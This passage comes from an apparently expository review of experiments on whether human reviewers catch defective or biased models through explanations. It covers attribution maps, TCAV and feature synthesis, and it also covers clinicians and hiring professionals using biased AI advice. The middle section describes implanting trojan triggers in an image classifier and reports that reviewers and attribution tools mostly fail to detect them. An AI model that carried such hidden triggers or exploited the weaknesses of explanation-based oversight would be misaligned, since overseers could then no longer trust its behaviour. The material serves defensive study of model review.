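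| Attribution method | Sound model, median (mean) | Defective model, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With each method, most participants said that the defective model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on random labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and they overwhelmingly based that judgement on its predictions. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions and rely mainly on the predicted labels.

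For the model with planted backgrounds, that conclusion seems too negative about two of the methods, gradients and SmoothGrad. A median of 2 means that at least half of the ratings were 1 or 2. With gradients, the model's average rating was about 1.5 points lower than the sound model's, and with SmoothGrad it was about 1.8 points lower. Integrated gradients did fail, since participants rated the defective model slightly higher than the sound one.

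However, the maps may not have caused those differences. The experiment had no group that saw only the photographs and predictions, and a participant might well become suspicious after noticing that each breed always had the same scenery. The researchers also point out that people know something about dogs and can check the predicted breeds themselves. On an unfamiliar task, they might pay more attention to the maps.

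### Reviewers with and without a warning

In their 2022 work on hospital tags and blurred backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues ran a second experiment that included the missing comparison. They recruited 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious features. The participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of influential training images or, in the control condition, only the predictions.

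The table shows the median ratings. An asterisk marks the results that the researchers report as statistically significant.

| What reviewers saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

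Without a warning or an explanation, people gave both models a median rating of 4, so they did not tell from the predictions alone which model was defective. All three kinds of explanation lowered the defective model's rating to 3. The sound model's rating stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV, which suggests that these explanations helped people tell the two models apart. The influential training images lowered both ratings to 3, which would happen if they made people more suspicious in general.

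A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led uninformed participants to reject the defective model. A company that sold every model its testers did not reject would have sold this one. Still, the explanations made participants hesitate about a model they would otherwise have recommended, an effect the paper obscures by calling the methods "ineffective".

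Among the people who received a warning, only those with TCAV scores gave the defective model a median rating below 3. But the warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both models by one point, so the gap between the models was one point with or without it. Judging by the medians, the warning made TCAV users stricter but no better at distinguishing the models. The warning did not help people who had only the predictions, who gave the sound model a 3 and the defective one a 4.

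Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so these one-point differences are weak evidence. A few people changing their answers can move a median by a whole point, while a larger shift in opinion can leave it unchanged. The medians also don't show what share of people rejected each model, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

### Finding an implanted trigger

A reviewer may distrust a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could identify the feature itself. They implanted twelve *trojans* in an image classifier. A trojan is an association between a trigger and a wrong answer, which the classifier learns from altered training data. There were four trojans of each of these types:

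- **Patches.** A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture made the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** A picture redrawn with the texture of elephant skin became "ice cream".
- **Natural objects.** A picture that happened to contain a fork could become "cicada".

The natural objects are the closest to ordinary spurious features. The researchers changed the labels of some training pictures that already had forks, and the classifier learned the connection. Natural objects worked less reliably than the other types. The fork caused the wrong answer in 31% of test pictures, while every patch did so in more than 90%.

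The participants saw images made by *feature synthesis* rather than pictures containing the triggers. Feature synthesis creates images designed to push the classifier towards a chosen answer. If the classifier has learned to associate forks with cicadas, an image built to produce the answer "cicada" may look like a fork. One of the nine methods instead searched a large collection of real photographs for patches that affected the classifier in a similar way.

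Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 assigned to each of nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method brought the success rate above 50%. The group that saw all the images did best, but its lead was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored lower than the people on the same test, although it is far weaker than current models.

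In some ways this was easier than a real review. The participants knew that the classifier had a trigger, and the correct answer was always among the options. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks tend to learn trojans more strongly than other associations. But the participants had to recognise a feature from strange artificial images, while the husky reviewers could see the snow in real photographs. All the questions concerned implanted triggers, so the survey did not measure how often people would see a trigger in images from a classifier that had none.

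The same researchers tested 16 attribution tools without human participants. This time the pictures already contained a trigger patch, and the tools only had to highlight it. The researchers measured how well each tool's map correlated with the patch's true location across 100 pictures and two networks. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

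Most of the tools struggled to beat the edge detector. LIME and four others did somewhat better on average, but only *occlusion* beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. A map that is no better than an edge detector gives a reviewer little information about the model, even if it looks convincing. Occlusion can still miss very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

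### How faithful an explanation has to be

Reviewers may miss a spurious feature because of a problem with the explanation or because of how they read it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the quality of the explanations by creating them artificially. They showed 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree line graphs that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A graph belonged to class A if one short stretch had an added peak, and to class B if it had an added valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the explanation to know where to look.

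The explanation was a heatmap over the graph, and its correctness was the share of the relevant stretch it covered. Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, they predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average accuracy in predicting the AI | Described the right pattern |
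|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Nobody scored above 75% at the 70% and 55% levels, so heatmaps that were mostly in the right place were still almost useless. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people scored close to chance, while others did very well.

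The last column is more worrying than the accuracy figures, because people reviewing a model's reasons must be able to say what it relies on before they can judge whether that is legitimate. With perfectly correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people described the right pattern. Among the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, 12 described it correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some may simply have struggled to put an abstract shape into words. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At the 55% level, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than guesses.

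The simulated AI in this experiment was always right and used the pattern that really defined the classes, so the experiment did not involve a spurious feature. Baer and colleagues suggest a future study that varies the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately, which would show whether people notice a bad reason when the explanation reveals it accurately. They also chose abstract graphs so that nobody could use prior knowledge. A radiologist looking at a hospital tag has a lot of prior knowledge and might do much better.

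Evidence from real attribution methods is less clear. Baer and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Colin and colleagues in which people studied attribution maps of an image classifier and then predicted its answers to new pictures. Across several image tasks, a method's faithfulness scores had no clear link to how well people predicted. With some sets of pictures, people did worse with the higher-scoring methods. The methods also differed in how complicated their maps looked, which may have hidden any benefit of faithfulness.

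### The most an explanation could add

An explanation may also make little difference because the decision leaves little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to measure that room before testing an explanation on anyone. Suppose a person must choose an action a without knowing the true state s, and receives a payoff u(a, s). The person also has some information x about the case. The maximum value of that information is

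**Δ = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | x ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ]**

where E means an average. The first term is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who draws every useful conclusion from x. The second is the payoff from ignoring x and taking the same action every time, whichever action is best on average.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the models under review are defective, and a reviewer scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Accepting every model scores 0.9 on average, and a reviewer with perfect information would score 1, so Δ is at most 0.1. If half of the models were defective, Δ could be as high as 0.5. A reviewer who starts out worse than "accept everything" can gain more than Δ, but some of that gain would come from just telling the reviewer how rare defective models are, without an explanation.

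Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation that can be calculated from the input and the prediction, because they would already have drawn any conclusion it supports. Such explanations help real people only because people miss things. The proof is about decisions on a particular case, such as whether a patient is ill. Deciding whether the model itself is defective seems different, because an explanation can contain information about how the model works that a single input and prediction do not.

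They then reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people made decisions with help from an AI. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews, and were not very good at it without explanations. Heatmaps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Heatmaps of random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so most of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

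In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The analysis suggests this was because people's own judgements already captured most of what the explanations could have told them. This result is therefore weak evidence that an explanation method would fail on a harder task. Both experiments also measured whether people got the answer right, not whether they could tell that a model had reached the right answer for a bad reason.

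Guo and colleagues applied their method to one decision about a model, whether its training data had included toxic comments. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, and the explanations it received listed up to five important features from inside the model being judged. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they improved the judge's accuracy by only 2 points, and five improved it by 4. This shows that a judge can leave available evidence unused, but because the judge was not a person, it doesn't show how often people do.

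### Why the results conflict

People often cite the husky experiment as proof that explanations expose bad models, and the blinded study as proof that they don't. Three conditions explain much of the disagreement: whether reviewers suspect the feature, can see it, and look at inputs that contain it.

The reviewers in the husky study had good reason to suspect snow. They had studied machine learning, the researchers asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, and both of its mistakes involved the background. Twelve of them named snow or the background before they saw an explanation. The uninformed reviewers in the blinded study had no such clues. An explanation method can also depend on prior suspicion, since TCAV covers only concepts that someone has chosen to test. Prior suspicion probably matters less for text, because almost anyone can see that "Posting" does not belong on a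 list of words that supposedly indicate atheism.

Snow is also easy to see and describe. A reviewer can point to snow or a hospital tag on an attribution map. A blurred background has no outline, and attribution maps mostly failed to reveal it. Similarly, the style triggers in the survey by Casper and colleagues could affect the whole picture, and participants could not find them with any method.

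The third condition is easy to overlook, but an attribution map can't highlight a tag in an image that has no tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to choose inputs that contain the suspected feature and to explain the model's score for the class that the feature accompanied. A reviewer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can't choose inputs this way and has to rely on chance. If 2% of images have a tag, the chance of finding at least one among ten random images is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The reviewer would need about 150 images to raise it to 95%. In the husky experiment, reviewers looked at ten photographs that the researchers had selected, including one husky in snow and one wolf without snow.

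Feature synthesis avoids this problem by creating images that may show the feature, but people then have to recognise it. In the survey, they usually failed to do so, even with the answer in front of them.

Meeting the last two conditions was not enough in the 2020 experiment. The planted backgrounds were visible in the photographs, and most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part, but some of them still recommended the defective model. They may have cared more about its predictions, which were presumably good on the backgrounds it had learned. Reviewers need to know in advance that a bad reason is grounds for rejecting a model even when its answers are right.

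### How many rejected models are defective

Suppose a developer uses human reviewers to screen 1,000 models, 10% of which are defective. The reviewers flag 60% of the defective models (the hit rate) and 30% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). These figures are invented, because none of the experiments above reports both rates for this decision.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
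| Defective | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |

The reviewers reject 330 models, and only 60 of these are defective, or about 18%. Among the 670 they accept, 40 are defective, or 6%. With a hit rate h, a false-alarm rate f and a proportion b of defective models, the general formula is

**P(defective | rejected) = hb / ( hb + f(1 − b) )**

Here that is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or 18%. Sound models outnumber defective ones by nine to one, so false alarms have a large effect. Raising the hit rate from 60% to 90% would increase the figure only to 25%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 10% would increase it to 40%. This is one reason to worry about attribution maps that highlight a tag even when the model ignores it.

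A second reviewer would help if the two made their mistakes independently. They would then both reject 36 of the defective models and 81 of the sound ones, so 31% of the models they both rejected would be defective. But two people looking at the same misleading map are likely to make the same mistake.

These reviewers judge 690 models correctly, whereas accepting every model would be correct for 900. Whether the reviewers are worth using depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If rejecting a sound model does 1 unit of harm and accepting a defective one does c units, the total harm is 100c from accepting every model, 40c + 270 from using the reviewers, and 900 from rejecting every model. Using the reviewers does the least harm when c is between 4.5 and 15.75. Below that range, accepting every model does the least harm, and above it, rejecting every model does.

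The developer can do better by testing each rejected model further, for example by computing its spurious score for the feature that the reviewer objected to. This would mean investigating 330 models instead of 1,000, and could clear many of the 270 sound models that the reviewers had rejected. It would not catch the 40 defective models that they had accepted.

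## How reviewers misjudge explanations

A reviewer can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. The mistake then comes from how people read explanations, so a more faithful explanation method would not prevent it.

### Cues that make no sense

A classifier trained to spot fake reviews of Chicago hotels can treat the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review is fake. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied how people interpret such a cue. They trained a simple classifier that weighs individual words on 800 genuine reviews by verified travellers and 800 fake ones by online workers. Words such as "bathroom", "street" and "small" pointed towards a genuine review, and "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband" towards a fake. They attribute the "Chicago" cue to a tendency among people writing fake reviews to use the hotel's full name, including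 the city.

Eight people then judged whether reviews were genuine after seeing the classifier's predictions. In one phase, they saw the predictive words highlighted with no further explanation. In the other, each highlighted word came with a sentence about a broader pattern, such as that fake reviews tend to mention prominent places and brands.

The bare words confused all eight participants. They tried to work out why the classifier had picked those words and came up with different reasons, which were often wrong. When they couldn't think of a reason, some ignored the highlighting. Similarly, a reviewer who did not recognise a hospital tag in the highlighted corner of an X-ray could invent a medical reason for the highlighting.

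With the fuller account, all eight reasoned about how people write fake reviews instead of puzzling over single words. Seven accepted some patterns and rejected others, depending on whether the patterns matched the signs they already looked for. Qu and colleagues call this calibrated trust, but the interviews don't establish that, because comparing an explanation with your own beliefs helps only if those beliefs are good, and untrained people are poor at spotting deception. The same group's earlier experiment with 220 people provides better evidence. Participants who had seen the patterns were later better at detecting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who had seen only the words.

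That experiment shows that people learned something about fake reviews from the patterns. It is less clear that the patterns help people judge the classifier, because they do not describe what it does. Language models had guessed them from a list of predictive words. When Qu and colleagues gave four language models all nine patterns, the models' accuracy at detecting fake reviews rose by 2 to 5 percentage points, so at least some of the patterns are probably real. But the classifier had learned only the word "Chicago", not the general pattern of naming the hotel's city. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged reviews that are fake with the share of fakes that it flags, fell from 0.88 on Chicago hotels to 0.70 on hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles.

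A reviewer who accepted the pattern might expect the classifier to treat repetition of "New York" as a sign that a review was fake, although it had learned no such rule. The fuller explanation was more plausible than the single word but less faithful to the classifier, so in this respect the confused participants understood the classifier more accurately.

Sometimes the missing context is the word next to the puzzling one. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines a classifier that treated "problems" as a sign of a favourable review because of the phrase "no problems". The paper's methods for finding and explaining such cues worked well in a study with 300 people.

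### Explanations with no content

People may also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. Researchers now call such an explanation a *placebo*. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1978 by showing that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebo explanations on 189 Americans in three equal groups. Participants had to choose the age at which someone should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. Starting later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. One group received no explanation, one a placebo, and one an "actionable" explanation, which contained information they could use in later cases.

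For a person who should wait until 70, the placebo just repeated that starting at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The actionable explanation added that the person would live a long time, so they should wait for higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

| Group | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
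| Placebo | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

The actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group, and the placebo group did no better than people with no explanation. The benefit of actionable explanations over none is less certain. Bonuses shrank with each year of error and fell to zero at four years. The actionable group earned significantly higher bonuses than the group with no explanation, but the difference in their average error could be due to chance.

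Although their results differed, the placebo and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is less surprising because only one of the three statements in the score was about satisfaction with the agent's explanations, and the other two were about enjoying the agent. The placebo also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did.

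Other questions were more informative. People who agreed that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39 between agreement and error), as did people who agreed that the explanations had helped (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). But participants answered after the test, and Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people who did well rated the explanations higher regardless of how good the explanations were.

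Placebo explanations do not always affect people the same way real ones do. Shymanski and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which real and placebo explanations raised trust in a recommendation system equally, and another in which meaningful heatmaps affected people's confidence differently from meaningless ones. A meaningless heatmap may be easier to spot than an empty sentence because people can see that it highlights the wrong place.

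A typical placebo explanation would be "the model recognised patterns associated with disease", which is true whether the model relies on the bones in the image or on the hospital tag. A reviewer could therefore reject an explanation as uninformative if it would also fit a defective model.

Misleading explanations can do more harm than empty ones because they can raise people's trust in a biased model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) found this increase in trust among law students.

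### The order in which errors appear

Reviewers usually judge many outputs in sequence, and the first few may affect how they judge the rest. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who first saw the system get things right understood it better, but relied on it too much and made more mistakes in their own decisions. People who saw its errors early underestimated it.

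If this also happened when reviewers corrected explanations, the quality of their feedback would depend on the order of the examples. But the participants in that experiment chose which examples to look at and could not correct the system. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues therefore ran two studies with 713 people in total. These were closer to explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations as well as its labels (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, 2025).

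Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing one face. A box on each photograph supposedly marked the region that had led an AI model to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when the boxes would be wrong.

In the first study, 359 people in three groups each judged the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

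In the second study, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs and believed that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, with 60% correct, so any difference between the groups there would have come from the first session.

Overlap in the table is the share of a box's area that two boxes have in common, where 1 is a perfect match.

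| Measure | Model improved | Model stayed the same | Model got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| Overlap of participants' boxes with the true face | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Overlap with the model's box, when it was wrong and the photograph was difficult | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rating of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| **Second study, second session** | | | |
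| Overlap of participants' boxes with the true face | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Overlap with the model's box, all photographs | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Rating of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The clearest sign of an order effect is in the second row, where people who had seen many errors early were slightly less likely to accept a wrong box on a difficult photograph. The effect disappeared between sessions, perhaps because participants reset their expectations when they heard about the update. There were also small differences in how accurately people handled correct and incorrect boxes, but these were not consistent across the two studies, and Pesenti and colleagues say they may be noise.

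These results are good evidence that order matters little when people correct the position of a box. The earlier finding concerned people making their own decisions with a system they could not correct, so these results don't refute it. Finding a face also doesn't require judging whether a feature is a legitimate basis for a prediction. A radiologist who has just approved ten sensible heatmaps might be more willing to excuse a doubtful eleventh, but neither study tested this.

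The difficulty of the photographs had a much larger effect than the order. In the first study, participants' boxes overlapped the true face by 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on difficult ones. On difficult photographs where the model's box was correct, their final boxes overlapped it by only 0.67, so participants were moving correct boxes to worse positions. A developer who trained the model on this feedback would teach it some of the reviewers' mistakes.

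### How giving feedback changes a reviewer's opinion

Correcting a model can also change what people think of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to check a simulated face detector on three rounds of 30 photographs. Some participants corrected the detector's boxes and believed it would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only marked each output as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers afterwards. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but the detector's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds, depending on the participant.

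People who corrected the detector's boxes trusted it less and thought it was less accurate, even when it improved after their corrections. Both effects were small. The type of feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% in estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

The two groups differed in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers, so either could have caused the effect. A follow-up study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated these two factors. Among 107 people, believing that the detector was learning made no significant difference. Those who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the detector had changed over time, but their trust and their estimates of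 its accuracy were not significantly lower. The follow-up therefore supports the 2020 finding less strongly than its abstract suggests. It is also not fully independent, because two of its four groups came from the original experiment.

The follow-up included two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computer science students, in which the task was closer to reviewing a model's reasons. A classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the answers and rated the words, and some also replaced words they thought irrelevant. Whether and how participants gave feedback had no significant effect on their trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy.

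Participants in all groups thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the experiment with students, they also rated the words it listed as more relevant in the last round than in the first. The later lists were no better on average, because the researchers had varied the order of the passages. They had also tampered with the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history.

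People became more accepting of a set of reasons that included deliberate mistakes. Participants rated whole lists of words, so the ratings don't show whether anyone overlooked the three mistakes. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually adjusted their own idea of a good reason to match the classifier's explanations. The researchers attribute the contrast with the face detector experiment to the choice of relevant words being partly a matter of opinion, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

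A reviewer's impression that a model has improved is poor evidence that a correction worked. If the reviewer objected to the model's use of a hospital tag, the developer can compute the spurious score before and after retraining to check the correction.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Order effects within a session are the easiest to deal with, because a developer can shuffle the examples. If effects carried over between sessions, the developer would need new reviewers each time, but Pesenti and colleagues found little sign that this is necessary.

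Another approach is to let reviewers explore an explanation instead of looking at a fixed picture. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. They compared a static version with three interactive ones:

- **Filtering.** A slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
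- **Overlays.** Pointing at part of the explanation displayed the name or position of the matching part of the bird.
- **Counterfactuals.** Menus changed features of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and participants could see how the prediction and explanation changed.

People preferred overlays to the static version, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. Twelve of the 24 participants found counterfactuals overwhelming. Six menus with two options each produced 64 possible birds, and participants usually coped by changing one feature at a time. Still, 20 participants found counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning, and six used them to correct their misreading of a static explanation.

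Counterfactuals seem the most promising of the three for finding spurious features, because they let a reviewer test a suspicion by changing the input. But Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people may keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believed. Writing down the expected result before each edit might help. The experiment did not include a defective model, so it doesn't show whether any of these displays would help reviewers catch one.

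Lakkaraju and Bastani tested interactive explanations of a biased model with six law students. The model predicted which defendants were too risky to release on bail, and the students could ask for different views of it, such as how it treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the method works.

Changing the type of explanation may help too. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that example-based explanations improved people's decisions, while feature-based explanations did not and made people rely too heavily on the AI. It attributes the difference to how people use their intuition to overrule an AI's prediction.

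*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that address the mistake a person is likely to make, instead of only justifying the AI's choice. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own, without making their AI-assisted decisions less accurate. Both experiments concerned decisions on individual cases, not judgements about whether a model was defective.

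Testing reviewers' understanding is a simpler remedy. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who saw explanations of single predictions overestimated how well they understood the model. The participants rated their understanding lower after taking a test on it. Before reviewers approve a model, a developer could ask them to predict how it will respond to several altered inputs.

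## Human review of biased predictions in medicine, hiring and lending

Most people who use AI predictions at work, such as doctors and loan officers, decide whether to follow a prediction about one person rather than whether to accept or reject the model. They see only a few of the model's predictions and often have little time, but they may know things about the case that were not in the model's input.

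Experiments on human review of biased predictions measure three outcomes: whether people notice that a model is biased, whether they override its advice, and whether their decisions become fairer overall. A reviewer can notice a bias and follow the advice anyway, or become so suspicious that they reject correct predictions along with wrong ones.

Decisions can become fairer between groups without becoming more accurate. Suppose reviewers wrongly turn down 40 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men. They then override the AI's rejections more often for women and less often for men, and wrongly turn down 30 of each. The gap between the groups has closed, but the reviewers still make 60 mistakes.

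### Diagnosing patients with a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

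The clinicians diagnosed the first two patients without AI, which gave a baseline. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. With these predictions, 226 randomly chosen clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on, and the other 231 saw only the predictions. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

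One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in these older patients. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the researchers thought the maps were obvious because they focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. The team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

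The trade news site AuntMinnie, in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, gives the accuracy in each condition:

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Sound model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model, prediction and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

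Explanations did not undo the harm. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2 points more accurate than those who did not, but Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Even if it were real, it would offset only a fifth of the loss in accuracy. With the sound model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 1.5 points more accurate. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the sound one.

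Most of the loss in accuracy with unexplained biased predictions came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. They were right 73% of the time without any help, so they would have done better to ignore the biased model.

Whether the AI helps on average therefore depends on how often it is biased. If a share b of cases involves a biased prediction, and the effects in the table hold, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is

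**2.9(1 − b) − 11.3b**

This is positive only if b is below about 20%, or about 33% with heatmaps. The difference between these limits is uncertain because the benefit of the heatmaps may be due to chance.

The researchers suggest several reasons the heatmaps failed. About two thirds of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, and they may have needed more practice with this kind of explanation. The maps may also have been less clear than the researchers thought. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that density is a sign of age, and that the model is using age to predict pneumonia. A sentence saying that the model relied on the patient's age would have been much easier to understand, and the researchers suggest that text might work better than images.

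The study mainly measured accuracy, so its results do not separate clinicians who missed the problem from those who noticed it and trusted the model anyway. It was also a web survey whose participants were younger than the average clinician. Clinicians in a real hospital can consult colleagues and order further tests, which might prevent some mistakes. But Rohan Khera and colleagues, in an editorial published with the study, expected time pressure to make such errors worse.

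More recent evidence also suggests that heatmaps help doctors little when the AI's predictions are good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons completed these conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

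### Hiring and lending with a warning about bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which reviewers did not have to discover the bias, because the researchers told them about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), set it up in three steps:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job. They also received money in a game and chose how much to pay back, which stood for repaying a loan.
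2. The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality.
3. The reviewers were 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the same two countries. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 474 had advice from a fair model, 477 had advice from a generic model, and 460 had no AI.

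Reviewers with AI advice saw each applicant's overall grade and a grade for each characteristic. Those using a generic model could see that it gave applicants two plus signs for being male and two minus signs for being female. The researchers also warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals advised by the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. Among those advised by the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. Those advised by the generic model preferred men to women and also discriminated against Italians.

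Reviewers often overrode the advice from either model. Even when the models graded one applicant two steps above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as reluctance to use the AI, not excessive trust in it. The advice still changed enough decisions to reverse the direction of the gender bias, so a high override rate is weak evidence that human review is preventing discrimination.

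Reviewers' own preferences also affected their choices, equally so whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model. A reviewer who preferred German applicants could override a fair model to choose one.

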